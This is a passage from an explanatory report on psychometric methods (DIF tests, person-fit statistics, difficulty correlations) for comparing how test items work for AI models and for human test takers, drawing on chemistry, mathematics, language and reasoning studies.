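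Takayama and Shimizu found a related pattern in MMLU's questions on high-school government and politics. Models with similar average scores fell into separate bands with different estimated abilities, and one band consisted mostly of models derived from Mistral. The Mistral-derived models seem to do well on somewhat different questions from the others. The bands nearly merged when Takayama and Shimizu gave more weight to the items that best separate strong models from weak ones, but they caution that this follows from how the method estimates ability, so it isn't evidence that the family differences had gone away.

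For newer commercial models the evidence is less direct. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks that cannot work as described. Some lack a prerequisite, like carrying water in a slotted spoon, and others have the wrong environment, like using a lighter 50 metres underwater. A third type violates time or biology, like buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, and a fourth breaks a rule, like paying with a photograph of banknotes. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model identified the problem and declined to go ahead:

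| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 27.2% | 30.3% | 36.9% | 52.8% |
| Wrong environment | 37.8% | 45.7% | 32.9% | 39.0% |
| Time or biology | 48.8% | 62.5% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| Broken rule | 51.1% | 63.1% | 45.4% | 46.4% |

Missing prerequisites are the hardest task type for Claude Opus 4.7 and the easiest for GPT-5.5. Compared with broken rules, they are about 1.4 logits harder for Claude and 0.3 logits easier for GPT-5.5. A difference in overall ability would not produce this reversal if all the items had the same discrimination. But these figures are averages over whole task types, and Wu and colleagues did not test for DIF. They also selected tasks that made one strong model fail, so selecting with a different model might have produced a set that was harder for another family.

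### Older and newer models

The table also shows that the order of difficulty can change between versions in the same model family. The four types have the same order in both versions of Claude, but missing prerequisites went from the second-hardest type for GPT-5.4 to the easiest for GPT-5.5.

The order of item difficulty is fairly stable across generations of open models. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of the MMLU items separately for 99 early models (Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2) and 606 more recent ones, including Llama 3, Qwen2 and Gemma. The two sets correlate at 0.832. Measurement error would keep the correlation below about 0.967 even if the true difficulties had not changed, so the correlation corrected for this error is about 0.86.

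A correlation this high is still compatible with a good deal of DIF. The difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.24 across the whole pool. If the spread is similar in both generations, a correlation of 0.86 implies that a typical item moves by a little over one unit relative to the others. For an item with a = 1, that is well above the 0.64-logit threshold for class C. This calculation is rough, partly because difficulty means little for items that hardly separate the models. In Takayama and Shimizu's analysis, 121 of the 270 high-school mathematics items did not separate the models at all.

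Comparing two generations of models also requires items that both have taken. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that older models attempted only the first 713 or 880 of the 1,055 problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming test that grows over time.

### The same items in different languages

Translation can change an item's difficulty even when the models stay the same. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on translated versions of two tests. On MGSM, 102 models answered 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and on MMLU, 103 models answered 400 questions in seven. The groups compared are therefore languages, with the same models in each.

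Dhar and colleagues chose the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. They used the anchors to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one, then tested the remaining items for shifts. On average, 48.3% of the tested MGSM items and 31.8% of the tested MMLU items showed significant DIF relative to English. The share ranged across languages from 34% to 63% on MGSM and from 21% to 69% on MMLU. Swahili had the highest share on MMLU and tied with Telugu for the highest on MGSM. The average shift was 1.14 logits on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU.

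These percentages cover only the less stable items, because the most stable ones were set aside as anchors. If all the anchors are free of DIF, the shares among all items are about 36% for MGSM and 24% for MMLU. The tests also treat related models as independent, which makes shifts look more certain than they are. But the difficulty rankings differ a lot between some languages, with a correlation of 0.19 between French and Telugu on MGSM, compared with 0.72 between German and Russian.

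A shift may come from a poor translation, an unfamiliar cultural reference or a model's weaker command of the language, and the DIF statistic does not separate these causes. Some of them could also affect people. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a reasoning question that requires knowledge of Korean history or law. That knowledge may be part of the skill for Korean users but irrelevant for others. A result about people and models in English therefore does not carry over to a translated version of the test.

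### When can models be pooled?

Pooling different model families can hide DIF as well as create it. Suppose an item has b = 0 for people, b = −1 for one model family and b = +1 for another, and everyone has θ = 0. The first family passes 73% of the time and the second 27%, so an equal mix passes 50% of the time, as people do. The pooled analysis would show no DIF, although the item is easier for the first family than for people and harder for the second. If the pool contained more models from the first family, the item would appear to favour AI.

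An analyst who treats "AI models" as one focal group needs evidence that the items' relative difficulties agree across the model families and generations in the pool. For a single item, it may be enough that its DIF relative to people has the same direction and a similar size in every family. Checking either condition requires many separately developed models whose abilities overlap with people's, and standard errors that account for repeated runs and common ancestry. The models should also take the test in the same language, with the same prompts, tools and scoring.

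The MMLU results suggest that the stricter condition fails for many items, even among open models. Unless there is evidence that the condition holds for a particular test, it is safer to compare people with each model family separately and to name the models and versions. The six chatbots in the chemistry study come from only three families, so even complete agreement among them would be limited evidence about AI models in general.

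## What have direct tests comparing students with chatbots found?

Very few researchers have run a DIF analysis on students and chatbots together. The main study is the one from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel that supplied the chemistry example. Zeinfeld and colleagues, who presented it at an educational data mining conference in June 2026, call it the first, to their knowledge, to apply DIF to chatbots' answers. *Assessing ChatGPT's Capability for Multiple Choice Questions Using RaschOnline* (Chow, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) had reported a DIF test, but it compared simulated men and women. Other researchers had examined whether a chatbot's full set of answers looks unusual next to those of students.

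### The Weizmann study

Besides the chemistry test, which the pupils took as practice for their school-leaving exam, the study used the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, with over 4,800 test takers. The chatbots were GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5. For each of the 20 runs per chatbot, the researchers opened a new session, attached the test as a PDF and asked for a list of final answers. A skipped item counted as wrong. They then thinned the data to about one chatbot run for every ten people. (The published chemistry pass rates for chatbots are all multiples of 1/96, and some of them, such as 97.9%, are impossible with 120 runs. They therefore seem to describe 96 runs.)

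For Mantel–Haenszel, the researchers sorted test takers into at most four bands by their score on the other items. They flagged an item if the difference was significant at the 5% level and the odds ratio was at least 1.5 in either direction. For logistic regression, they flagged an item if R² rose by at least 0.035 and either the group term or the score-by-group interaction was significant. Mantel–Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance exam items. Logistic regression flagged ten on each test.

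On the entrance exam, six of the ten favoured chatbots and four favoured people, according to logistic regression. Seven of the ten showed non-uniform DIF. The table shows the ten chemistry items, with the side that each method favoured and what two chemistry experts saw in the item:

| Item | Students right | Chatbots right | Favoured side, logistic regression | Favoured side, Mantel–Haenszel | What the item requires, according to the experts |
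|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 56% | 87% | Chatbots | Students | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms |
| 16 | 43% | 92% | Chatbots | Students | Tracking moles, volume and concentration over several steps |
| 17 | 48% | 98% | Chatbots | Students | Applying conservation of mass to the whole system, not just the metal |
| 19 | 37% | 80% | Chatbots | Students | Assigning oxidation states and following the electrons |
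| 5 | 92% | 80% | Students | Chatbots | No explanation |
| 6 | 92% | 48% | Students | Chatbots | Reading particle diagrams and labels |
| 7 | 97% | 67% | Students | Chatbots | Reading particle diagrams and labels |
| 14 | 83% | 46% | Students | Chatbots | Careful reading, then a calculation in several stages |
| 15 | 78% | 37% | Students | Chatbots | Seeing what "under the same conditions" implies about gases |
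| 22 | 66% | 24% | Students | Chatbots | No explanation |

The experts, one of whom leads the national team that analyses the school-leaving chemistry exam each year, concluded that chatbots do well when a formal rule settles the answer and avoid wrong options designed to attract students with common misconceptions. In item 12, for example, many students think of salt as made of atoms that separate in water. The experts thought students do better when an item depends on a diagram, subtle wording or a long calculation.

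These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The experts knew which side each item favoured before they began, and they reviewed only flagged items, so they could not check whether their explanations also fit unflagged ones. Zeinfeld and colleagues list this as a limitation. If half of the unflagged items also contain diagrams or subtle wording, those features explain little. Long calculations do not clearly distinguish the items that favoured students from those that favoured chatbots, since item 16 also takes several steps and chatbots did much better on it than students. The prompt may also have affected the results. It asked only for final answers, so the older chatbots may have had little chance to write out their working, which would hurt them most on calculations like item 14.

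Translation problems can also cause a large gap. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) compares chatbots with 267 first-year physics students on 21 questions about relative motion. GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of runs on an item that 87% of the students got right, because of a quirk in the English translation it received. A DIF test would probably flag such an item, but someone would have to read the model's working to discover that the physics was not the problem.

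### Which chatbots do the results describe?

The chatbots' total scores have two peaks, one for the older versions and one for the newer, which makes the item results harder to interpret. The pooled pass rate on item 6 was 48%. It would be close to that, at 50%, if the newer versions always passed and the older ones always failed, or if every chatbot passed about half the time. The published rates do not separate the versions, so we can't tell whether item 6 was hard for chatbots in general or only for the 2024 versions. Zeinfeld and colleagues did check their method on the older versions alone, and they acknowledge that the two peaks may leave less usable data in each score band.

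They also raise the possibility that the newer versions' training data included the tests. An item that a chatbot had memorised would then appear to favour chatbots. Both tests also mix different kinds of task, such as interpreting pictures and following algorithms, so some of the DIF may come from measuring several abilities in one test, or from differences among the chatbots, rather than from a fault in any particular item.

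### The two methods disagree on every item they share

On each test, the two methods had ten flagged items in common. For all 20, the published direction under Mantel–Haenszel is the opposite of that under logistic regression. If noise caused the disagreement, the methods would agree on some items, so this result suggests that one set of labels is reversed.

The chemistry pass rates indicate that the Mantel–Haenszel labels are the wrong ones. All 17 chemistry items flagged with Mantel–Haenszel, including item 6 discussed earlier, have a label that contradicts the raw pass rates, while all ten flagged with logistic regression have a label that agrees with them. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the two groups, or inverted the odds ratio, in the Mantel–Haenszel analysis. If the Mantel–Haenszel labels were reversed, the two methods would agree on the direction of all 20 shared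 items.

Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the conflict as genuine. They cite items 6 and 7 as examples of DIF in the chatbots' favour that raw averages would hide. The conference proceedings version has the same labels as the web version, and no correction seems to have appeared. Their main claim did become more cautious. In the March preprint, *Assessment Design in the AI Era* (2026), they wrote that DIF analysis provides "a robust framework" for understanding where chatbots and people diverge. By June they wrote only that it may provide a framework grounded in theory.

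The main findings hold despite this problem, because the experts worked from the logistic regression results. But the researchers distrusted Mantel–Haenszel partly because of the disagreement, and that reason largely disappears if the labels are reversed.

### What the placebo test could and could not catch

Their other reason was a placebo test, in which they replaced the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people and repeated both analyses, doing this 50 times for each test. Since both groups came from the same population, any flagged item was a false alarm. Logistic regression flagged no items on the entrance exam. Mantel–Haenszel produced false alarms on many items, which Zeinfeld and colleagues describe as considerable noise.

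The numbers do not really support that description. The published counts for Mantel–Haenszel on the entrance exam add up to 67 false alarms in 2,000 item tests, or 3.4%, compared with the roughly 5% expected from a test at the 5% level. No item on either exam had more than five false alarms in 50 runs, which is unremarkable with this many items.

Logistic regression did better mostly because its effect-size threshold was stricter. With 60 people in the placebo group and 600 in the other, an item that half of them pass would reach the required rise in R² by chance less than once in a million tries. Under Mantel–Haenszel, the effect-size rule excluded almost nothing, because in a group of 60 a difference is significant only if its odds ratio reaches about 1.7, which is already above the threshold of 1.5.

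Logistic regression produced between 8 and 11 false alarms in 50 runs on each of three chemistry items (5, 9 and 10). Zeinfeld and colleagues found that all three had very low item–total correlations (0.11, 0.08 and 0.04). An item–total correlation is the correlation, among students, between getting the item right and the score on the rest of the test, so it measures how well the item separates strong students from weak ones. They recommend applying logistic regression only to items with a correlation of at least 0.20, a conventional cut-off, which removes item 5 from the list above. The three items are also easy, with more than 92% of students passing each one, and the R² threshold is lower for easy items. The filter seems sensible, but the evidence for it comes from three items on one test.

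A more serious problem is that the placebo groups consisted of 60 separate people, while the chatbot group consisted of repeated runs of six systems. As the earlier design effect calculation showed, repeated runs can carry far less information than the same number of separate test takers. A fairer placebo would pick six students and copy each answer sheet 20 times. For an item without DIF that half of all students pass, exactly three of the six will pass in only 31% of draws. In the other 69%, the copied group's pass rate will be at most 33% or at least 67%, and with 120 rows Mantel–Haenszel would normally flag the item. The true figure would be lower, because this calculation ignores the matching and real runs are not exact copies. The higher threshold for logistic regression would prevent many of these false alarms, though its product term can also pick up an accidental pattern among six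 test takers.

If we count six test takers instead of 120, the evidence about any particular item is modest. Suppose that three of the six chatbots fail item 6. The chance that at least three of six random students would fail it is about 0.9%. If all six chatbots pass item 16, the chance that six random students would all pass it is about 0.6%. Neither result would be strong evidence on its own, because the test has 22 items. But items 7 and 17 have gaps that would be nearly as rare, and so many are unlikely to turn up by chance on one short test. It is therefore quite likely that some chemistry items worked differently for these chatbots and these students.

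### Does a chatbot's answer sheet look like a student's?

The earlier studies grew out of a concern about cheating. Multiple-choice answers have no writing style to analyse, so a teacher who suspects that a student used a chatbot can look only at which items the student got right and wrong. Person-fit statistics measure how unusual that pattern is, given how hard the items are for the whole group.

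The simplest, G, goes back to the sociologist Louis Guttman. It counts the pairs of items in which a test taker got the harder one right and the easier one wrong. Take five of the chemistry items in order of difficulty for students: 7, 6, 14, 12 and 16. A student who passes only the first three has a G of 0. A chatbot that passes 7, 12 and 16 but fails 6 and 14 has a G of 4, since both 12 and 16 are harder than each of the two it failed. With three right answers out of five, the highest possible G is 6. A version called G* divides G by this maximum, so it runs from 0 to 1, and the chatbot's G* is 4/6 = 0.67. Another statistic, U3, also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to a reversal when the two items differ more in difficulty. ZU3 standardizes U3 to take the total score into account.

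In a Rasch analysis, the usual measure is outfit. The analyst takes the difference between each answer (1 or 0) and the predicted probability of a right answer, squares it, divides by the variance of the answer, and averages over all items. On an item that a test taker should pass 90% of the time, a right answer contributes 0.11 and a wrong one contributes 9. The expected average is 1, but a few failures on easy items can raise outfit a lot. Infit is a similar average that gives less weight to items far from the test taker's level.

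In *Identifying Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Use on Multiple-Choice, General Chemistry Exams*, Sorenson and Hanson (2024) applied Rasch analysis to 20 exams from a second general chemistry course. The exams covered five semesters and nearly 1,000 questions, according to Florida State University's *New FSU research shows statistical analysis can detect when ChatGPT is used* (2024). Inside Higher Ed reported that the chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5.

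ChatGPT's average score, estimated ability and ordinary outfit were not enough to tell it from the students. Sorenson and Hanson separated them much better by fixing the ability scale on questions with high success rates and then refitting the rest. ChatGPT's answers then stood out, both in standardised outfit and in how far its estimated ability shifted. With a threshold low enough to catch every ChatGPT answer sheet, they wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of students on most of the exams. Fixing the scale on selected questions is in effect a choice of anchor items, and the improvement shows again how much that choice can matter.

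News accounts make the pattern sound starker. Florida State University quotes Hanson as reporting a false positive rate of almost zero, and Inside Higher Ed describes ChatGPT as getting nearly every difficult question right and nearly every easy one wrong. If ChatGPT had typically answered this way, the ordinary outfit statistic would have easily detected it. A false positive rate just under 10% is also far from zero. In a class of 300 with ten ChatGPT users, up to 29 innocent students could be flagged along with the ten.

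Strugatski and Alexandron, who later worked on the DIF study, used the same chemistry test and a 20-item quantitative section of an entrance exam in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses* (2024). They ran GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20 times each and mixed each chatbot's runs with responses from 380 students, so that the chatbot made up 5% of each dataset. On both tests, all three chatbots had more unusual answer patterns than the students by all four statistics used (G, G*, U3 and ZU3). Each of the 24 differences had a p-value below 0.00001.

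These p-values again treat repeated runs as separate test takers. The more persuasive evidence is that three chatbots from different companies misfit in the same direction on two quite different tests. The chatbots also differed from one another, which is another reason not to treat chatbots as one group. On the chemistry test, GPT-4o differed significantly from both Gemini and Claude on two of the statistics, and on the entrance exam Gemini and Claude differed from each other on three.

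### Misfit depends on who sets the difficulties

Strugatski and Alexandron then kept the 20 runs and reduced the number of students, first to 180 and then to 60, so that chatbots made up 10% and 25% of the data. Nearly all the differences remained at 10%, but most disappeared at 25%. At 25%, ZU3 no longer distinguished any chatbot from the students on either test, and on the chemistry test only G still distinguished GPT-4o and Claude.

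The smaller sample explains little of this. With 60 students instead of 380, the test statistic for a difference of the same size should shrink by only about 11%. The main reason is probably that the chatbots' answers had begun to influence which items counted as hard. Pass rates from the later study illustrate this for items 3 and 15 of the chemistry test. Among students, 78% pass item 15 and only 60% pass item 3, so a chatbot that passes item 3 and fails item 15 looks odd. In a mixture with 25% chatbots, the two pass rates are almost the same, with item 3 very slightly easier, so the same two answers no longer look odd.

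Psychometricians call this problem calibration bias. *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* (2025) proposes adding a separate component for unusual answer patterns when estimating the model, instead of removing them afterwards. The problem is easier to avoid when comparing people with chatbots, because the researcher knows which answers came from whom. The researcher can estimate item difficulties from the people's answers alone, then check how well the chatbots' answers fit.

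Not every study finds that models misfit. In *Assessing the Performance of Chatbots on the Taiwan Psychiatry Licensing Examination*, OpenAI's o1-preview had an infit of 1.09 and an outfit of 0.63, both within the customary range of 0.5 to 1.5. Its estimated ability was 1.92 logits above the pass mark, so it can't have made many mistakes, which left limited room for an unusual pattern of errors. Acceptable fit is also evidence of similarity to people only if the item difficulties were estimated from people's answers.

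Answers can misfit the Rasch model by being too predictable as well as too erratic, and an infit below 0.70 indicates that they are too predictable. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compares human answers about computer and mobile-device skills with answers that language models generated. On the mobile-device questions, 53% of the model-generated records had an infit below 0.70, compared with 37% of the human ones. On the computer questions, the shares were 43% and 38%. Many people therefore misfit too, although infit is unstable for individuals here because each scale had only seven items.

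### What misfit says about invariance

If every item had the same response curve for chatbots and students, chatbots' answers would misfit the item response model about as often as those of students of the same ability. Misfit that recurs across chatbots and tests is therefore evidence against invariance, provided the model describes the students well.

A person-fit statistic gives less specific evidence than a DIF test because it condenses a whole answer sheet into one number and does not show which items caused the misfit. Two chatbots can have the same G after failing different items. Misfit can also come from guessing or from conditions unrelated to cheating, such as learning disabilities, which Strugatski and Alexandron mention. Repeated runs can partly separate these causes. If a chatbot is guessing, its surprising errors should fall on different items from run to run, whereas DIF should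 produce them repeatedly on the same items.

Good fit is even weaker evidence that items work the same way for chatbots and people. Like the DIF tests, fit statistics would miss an extra difficulty for chatbots that was the same on every item. Good fit also means little when a chatbot gets everything right. Chow and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten vocabulary questions from Taiwan's 2023 college entrance exam, and it got all ten right. They placed it at 4.66 logits, a grade A relative to 300 simulated students, and found no aberrant answers. A perfect score could not have contained any, even if half of the questions had been much easier for ChatGPT than for people and the other half much harder.

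## How closely does item difficulty for models follow item difficulty for people?

A DIF test needs individual answer sheets from both people and models, which researchers seldom have. Pass rates are much easier to find, so many studies correlate the items' difficulty for people with their difficulty for models. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of difficulties lie on a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. A rank correlation compares only the order of difficulty.

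On exams and reasoning tests, correlations between item difficulty for models and for people range from slightly negative to nearly 0.9. Much of the variation comes from which models took the test, how the researchers measured difficulty, and whether the models made enough mistakes to show which items are hard for them. Even when the correlation is high, many items can still show DIF.

Item difficulty for models here means how hard the items are for models to answer, which is different from how hard models think the items are for students. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) collected estimates of difficulty for students from ten models, covering 1,031 questions from Brazil's ENEM exam. At best, the estimates ranked the questions moderately well.

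### Six models on the same 20 algebra questions

One of the highest correlations comes from an older model. Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024), in *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation*, gave 20 college algebra questions to six models in use at the time and collected 150 answer sheets from each. At least 99 American undergraduates, recruited online, had answered each question. The researchers estimated Rasch difficulties separately from the students' answers and from each model's:

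| Model | Correlation with human difficulty | Rank correlation | Typical error, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.68 | 0.61 | 2.67 |
| Command R Plus | 0.65 | 0.72 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 4.03 |
| Llama 2 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 1.37 |

Every row uses the same questions and students, so the differences come from the models. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 had the two highest average abilities, but item difficulty closely followed human difficulty for one and hardly at all for the other. It therefore makes little sense to quote a single correlation between "AI" and human difficulty for this test.

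With 20 items, each coefficient is also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-3.5's 0.83 runs from about 0.61 to 0.93. This estimate is precise enough to distinguish GPT-3.5 from Llama 2, but not from GPT-4.

### Larger exams

National exams provide many more items and a far better measure of human difficulty. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) collects 339 mathematics items from twelve years of the Korean university entrance exam. Each item's human difficulty is the share of candidates, out of hundreds of thousands, who got it wrong. The models tested include GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025, and many smaller ones.

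Human error rates explained 27% of the variation between items in the models' average accuracy when the models had to answer almost immediately, and 18% when they could reason at length first. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42.

Several features of the study probably lower these figures. Error rates are available only for the more heavily weighted items, so the easiest ones are missing, and a narrower range of difficulty usually lowers a correlation. The error rates also come from different years and exam tracks, whose candidates may have differed in ability. The models had to produce their own answers to questions that were often multiple-choice for the students. Answers leaked into the training data could also distort the comparison, since a model can reproduce a memorized answer to a hard question as easily as to an easy one. But Park and colleagues found no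 drop in GPT-5's accuracy on the exam that took place after its training data ended.

Correlations are weaker still for some other subjects. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) tested 18 open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Phi and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The items were 549 multiple-choice questions on reading, history and economics from a national assessment of American pupils, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge tests for learners of English.

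Correlations were highest on the Cambridge questions for intermediate learners, ranging from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. On the American items, most of the clear correlations were in reading and eighth-grade history. On some fourth-grade history items, several models had a significant negative correlation, meaning they were more confident in the right answer when the item was harder for pupils. Neither the size of a model nor its family made a clear difference.

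Säuberli and colleagues measured an item's difficulty for a model by the probability the model assigned to the letter of the right option, without reasoning first, rather than by its failure rate. They also adjusted each model's confidence to fit the human answers as well as possible before comparing the two, and they describe the results as a best case. Models that reason before they answer might behave quite differently on the same questions.

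### When human difficulty is a label and not a success rate

The most negative findings come from a study in which no people answered the questions. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated Rasch difficulties for the questions in six AI benchmarks, using the answers of 4,354 to 5,870 open models per benchmark. They compared these estimates with what they call human-based measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings, the length of the question or answer, and the number of steps in the solution.

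Most of the rank correlations were weak or absent. The highest were 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps on a set of school arithmetic problems. But the correlation with the number of steps was −0.08 on the competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation with answer length was −0.28.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their difficulty estimates for models are solid, since models from a newer family that played no part in the estimates also did steadily worse on the items estimated to be harder. Their measures of human difficulty, such as grade level and answer length, are much weaker. A ninth-grade question on a topic that everyone remembers may be easier than a fifth-grade question that most people get wrong, and a long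 answer can be easy to write. These measures also don't agree consistently with one another, so difficulty for models could hardly match all of them.

In the Korean data, examiners label each item's difficulty by giving it three or four points, depending on how demanding they think it is. These labels explained 15% of the variation in the models' accuracy without long reasoning and 5% with it, while the candidates' actual error rates explained 27% and 18%. The comparison is a little unfair to the examiners, since a label with only two values can't explain much variation. Because labels can lose this much information, the low correlations on the six benchmarks are weak evidence about the items that people would get wrong.

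### Code and everyday reasoning

Two studies from 2026 use tasks from outside school subjects. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), the task is to read a short computer program and predict its output. Each of the 20 programs has five versions that do the same thing but differ in how hard they are to read, for example because some have meaningless or misleading variable names. Fifty computer science students had done the tasks in an earlier study.

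The seven models are small and date from 2023 to 2025. For the four trained to reason step by step, the rank correlation with the students' accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three, it was between 0.02 and 0.10, which is not distinguishable from zero.

Phi-4 Mini has the highest correlation, 0.47, but it got only 3% to 6% of the tasks right, or about 106 right answers in 2,500 attempts. One of the 21 prompts, which included a worked example, produced about 41 of those answers. With so few successes, the correlation could easily change with the prompt. The correlation of 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is more useful because that model got more than half of the tasks right. However, the tasks include five versions of each program, so the evidence is closer to that from 20 items than from 100.

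Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 models about everyday situations. In one question, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the test taker chooses whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The questions fell into 11 categories, each in two formats. For Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small open model from Google, average scores across the 22 combinations correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy. On 96 further items, which varied only in details that should not affect the answer, such as whether the food is coffee or stew, the correlation was 0.40.

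The two figures come from different items, but correlations between averages are usually higher than correlations between single items. Suppose half of the variation in difficulty lies between categories and is identical for people and models, while the other half is specific to each item and unrelated in the two groups. The item-level correlation is then 0.5. If researchers average 20 items per category, most of the item-specific part cancels out, and the correlation between category averages is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5/20) = 0.95. A high correlation between averages is therefore weak evidence about DIF, which concerns single items. Gemma 4 12B also fitted the human data best of the 46 models, so 0.89 is not typical of them.

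### Does agreement fall as models improve?

In the everyday reasoning study, the strongest models were more accurate than people, but their accuracy tracked human accuracy less closely than weaker models' accuracy did. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the questions right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, against 71% for people. On the Korean exam, the correlation also fell, from about 0.52 to 0.42, when the models could reason at length.

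In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) report a larger drop within a single model. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 2025 open model, on nearly 4,000 problems from American mathematics competitions at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Difficulty for people was estimated from students' results. The correlation between human difficulty and difficulty for the model fell from about 0.65 at low effort to about 0.45 at high effort. They conclude that human and model difficulty diverge as models become more capable.

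However, difficulty for the model here is a prediction from a probe, a simple formula that estimates how often the model will succeed from its internal activity before it begins to answer. The researchers trained the probe on 640 problems, with five attempts at each. The probe's correlation with the model's actual success rate also fell, from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort. Both correlations dropped by about 31%. This pattern could reflect a real divergence between difficulty for people and difficulty for the model, or the probe may have become less accurate because the model made fewer mistakes to train it on.

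Other results do not fit a steady decline. Of the models that read code, the two most accurate were among those whose item difficulty followed the students' most closely. In the Korean study, Park and colleagues measured how much a model's error rate rises for each percentage point of human error. Long reasoning doubled this slope from 0.44 to 0.88 for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, but reduced it to below 0.4 for the leading commercial models.

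Agreement thus seems highest when a model is about as able as the people, and lower when it is much weaker or stronger. Some of this drop would occur with any set of items, because scores near 0% or 100% hide differences in difficulty between items.

### What a ceiling does to the correlation

A calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that every item works in exactly the same way for a model as for people. All discriminations are 1, and the difficulties follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researchers know the human difficulties perfectly and measure difficulty for the model by the share of runs in which it fails the item. The correlation they can expect depends on the model's ability and on the number of runs:

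| Model's ability | Average pass rate | Expected correlation, 5 runs per item | Expected correlation, 20 runs per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.33 | 0.54 |

No item has DIF in this example, yet with five runs the correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.33 as the model improves. At an ability of 4, the model fails fewer than 3% of its attempts, and chance largely determines which items it fails. The same happens with a very weak model, because chance largely determines which few items it gets right.

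Recent models often score at one of these extremes. On the Korean exam, GPT-5.1 got 8.8% of the items right without reasoning and 93.2% with it. Gemini 3 Pro reached 99.4% at its highest setting, or about two errors in 339 items. Two errors are too few to determine whether the same items are hard for the model and the candidates.

In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight model configurations 536 times each on 15 fraction items that 536 middle-school students had taken. The rank correlations between the models' pass rates and the students' ranged from 0.00 for Gemini 3.0 Flash without reasoning to 0.82 for Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning. The researchers prompted the models for a typical examinee's answers, so the correlations partly reflect how well the models imitate students.

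Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different answer sheets in 536 runs, one of them with every answer right, so its ranking of the items rests on four patterns of error. The perfect sheet made up 64% of the runs. For the same answers, the rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.82 when Zhou and colleagues used pass rates and 0.66 when they used Rasch difficulties. For DeepSeek V3.2 in reasoning mode, the two figures were 0.36 and 0.08. When every test taker answers every item, the Rasch model should rank the items in the same order as their pass rates. These gaps therefore probably come from items that nearly every run got right, where differences in difficulty are close to arbitrary.

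### Correcting for noise

Psychometricians have a standard correction for noise. The reliability of a set of difficulties is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between items, so it runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise). If the errors in the two sets are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability for people × reliability for models)

Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. To correct for it, the analyst divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For example, if the observed correlation is 0.45 and the reliability is 0.95 for the human difficulties and 0.50 for the model's, the estimated true correlation is 0.45/√(0.95 × 0.50) = 0.65.

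These happen to be GPT-OSS-20B's correlations at high and low effort, but the decline may still not be real, because the low-effort correlation also needs correcting. For noise to explain the whole decline, the reliability on the model's side would have to fall by about half between low and high effort. The model's accuracy on three other mathematics tests rose only from 86.6% to 92.0%, so a ceiling effect alone probably explains only part of the decline.

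The correction is accurate only if the reliabilities are. If the model's reliability were 0.30 instead of 0.50, the corrected figure would be 0.84, and at 0.20 it would be 1.03, which is impossible for a correlation. Researchers can estimate reliability by splitting the answers into two random halves, calculating the item difficulties in each half and comparing them. Few of these studies report reliability for both people and models, but some publish numbers that allow a rough estimate.

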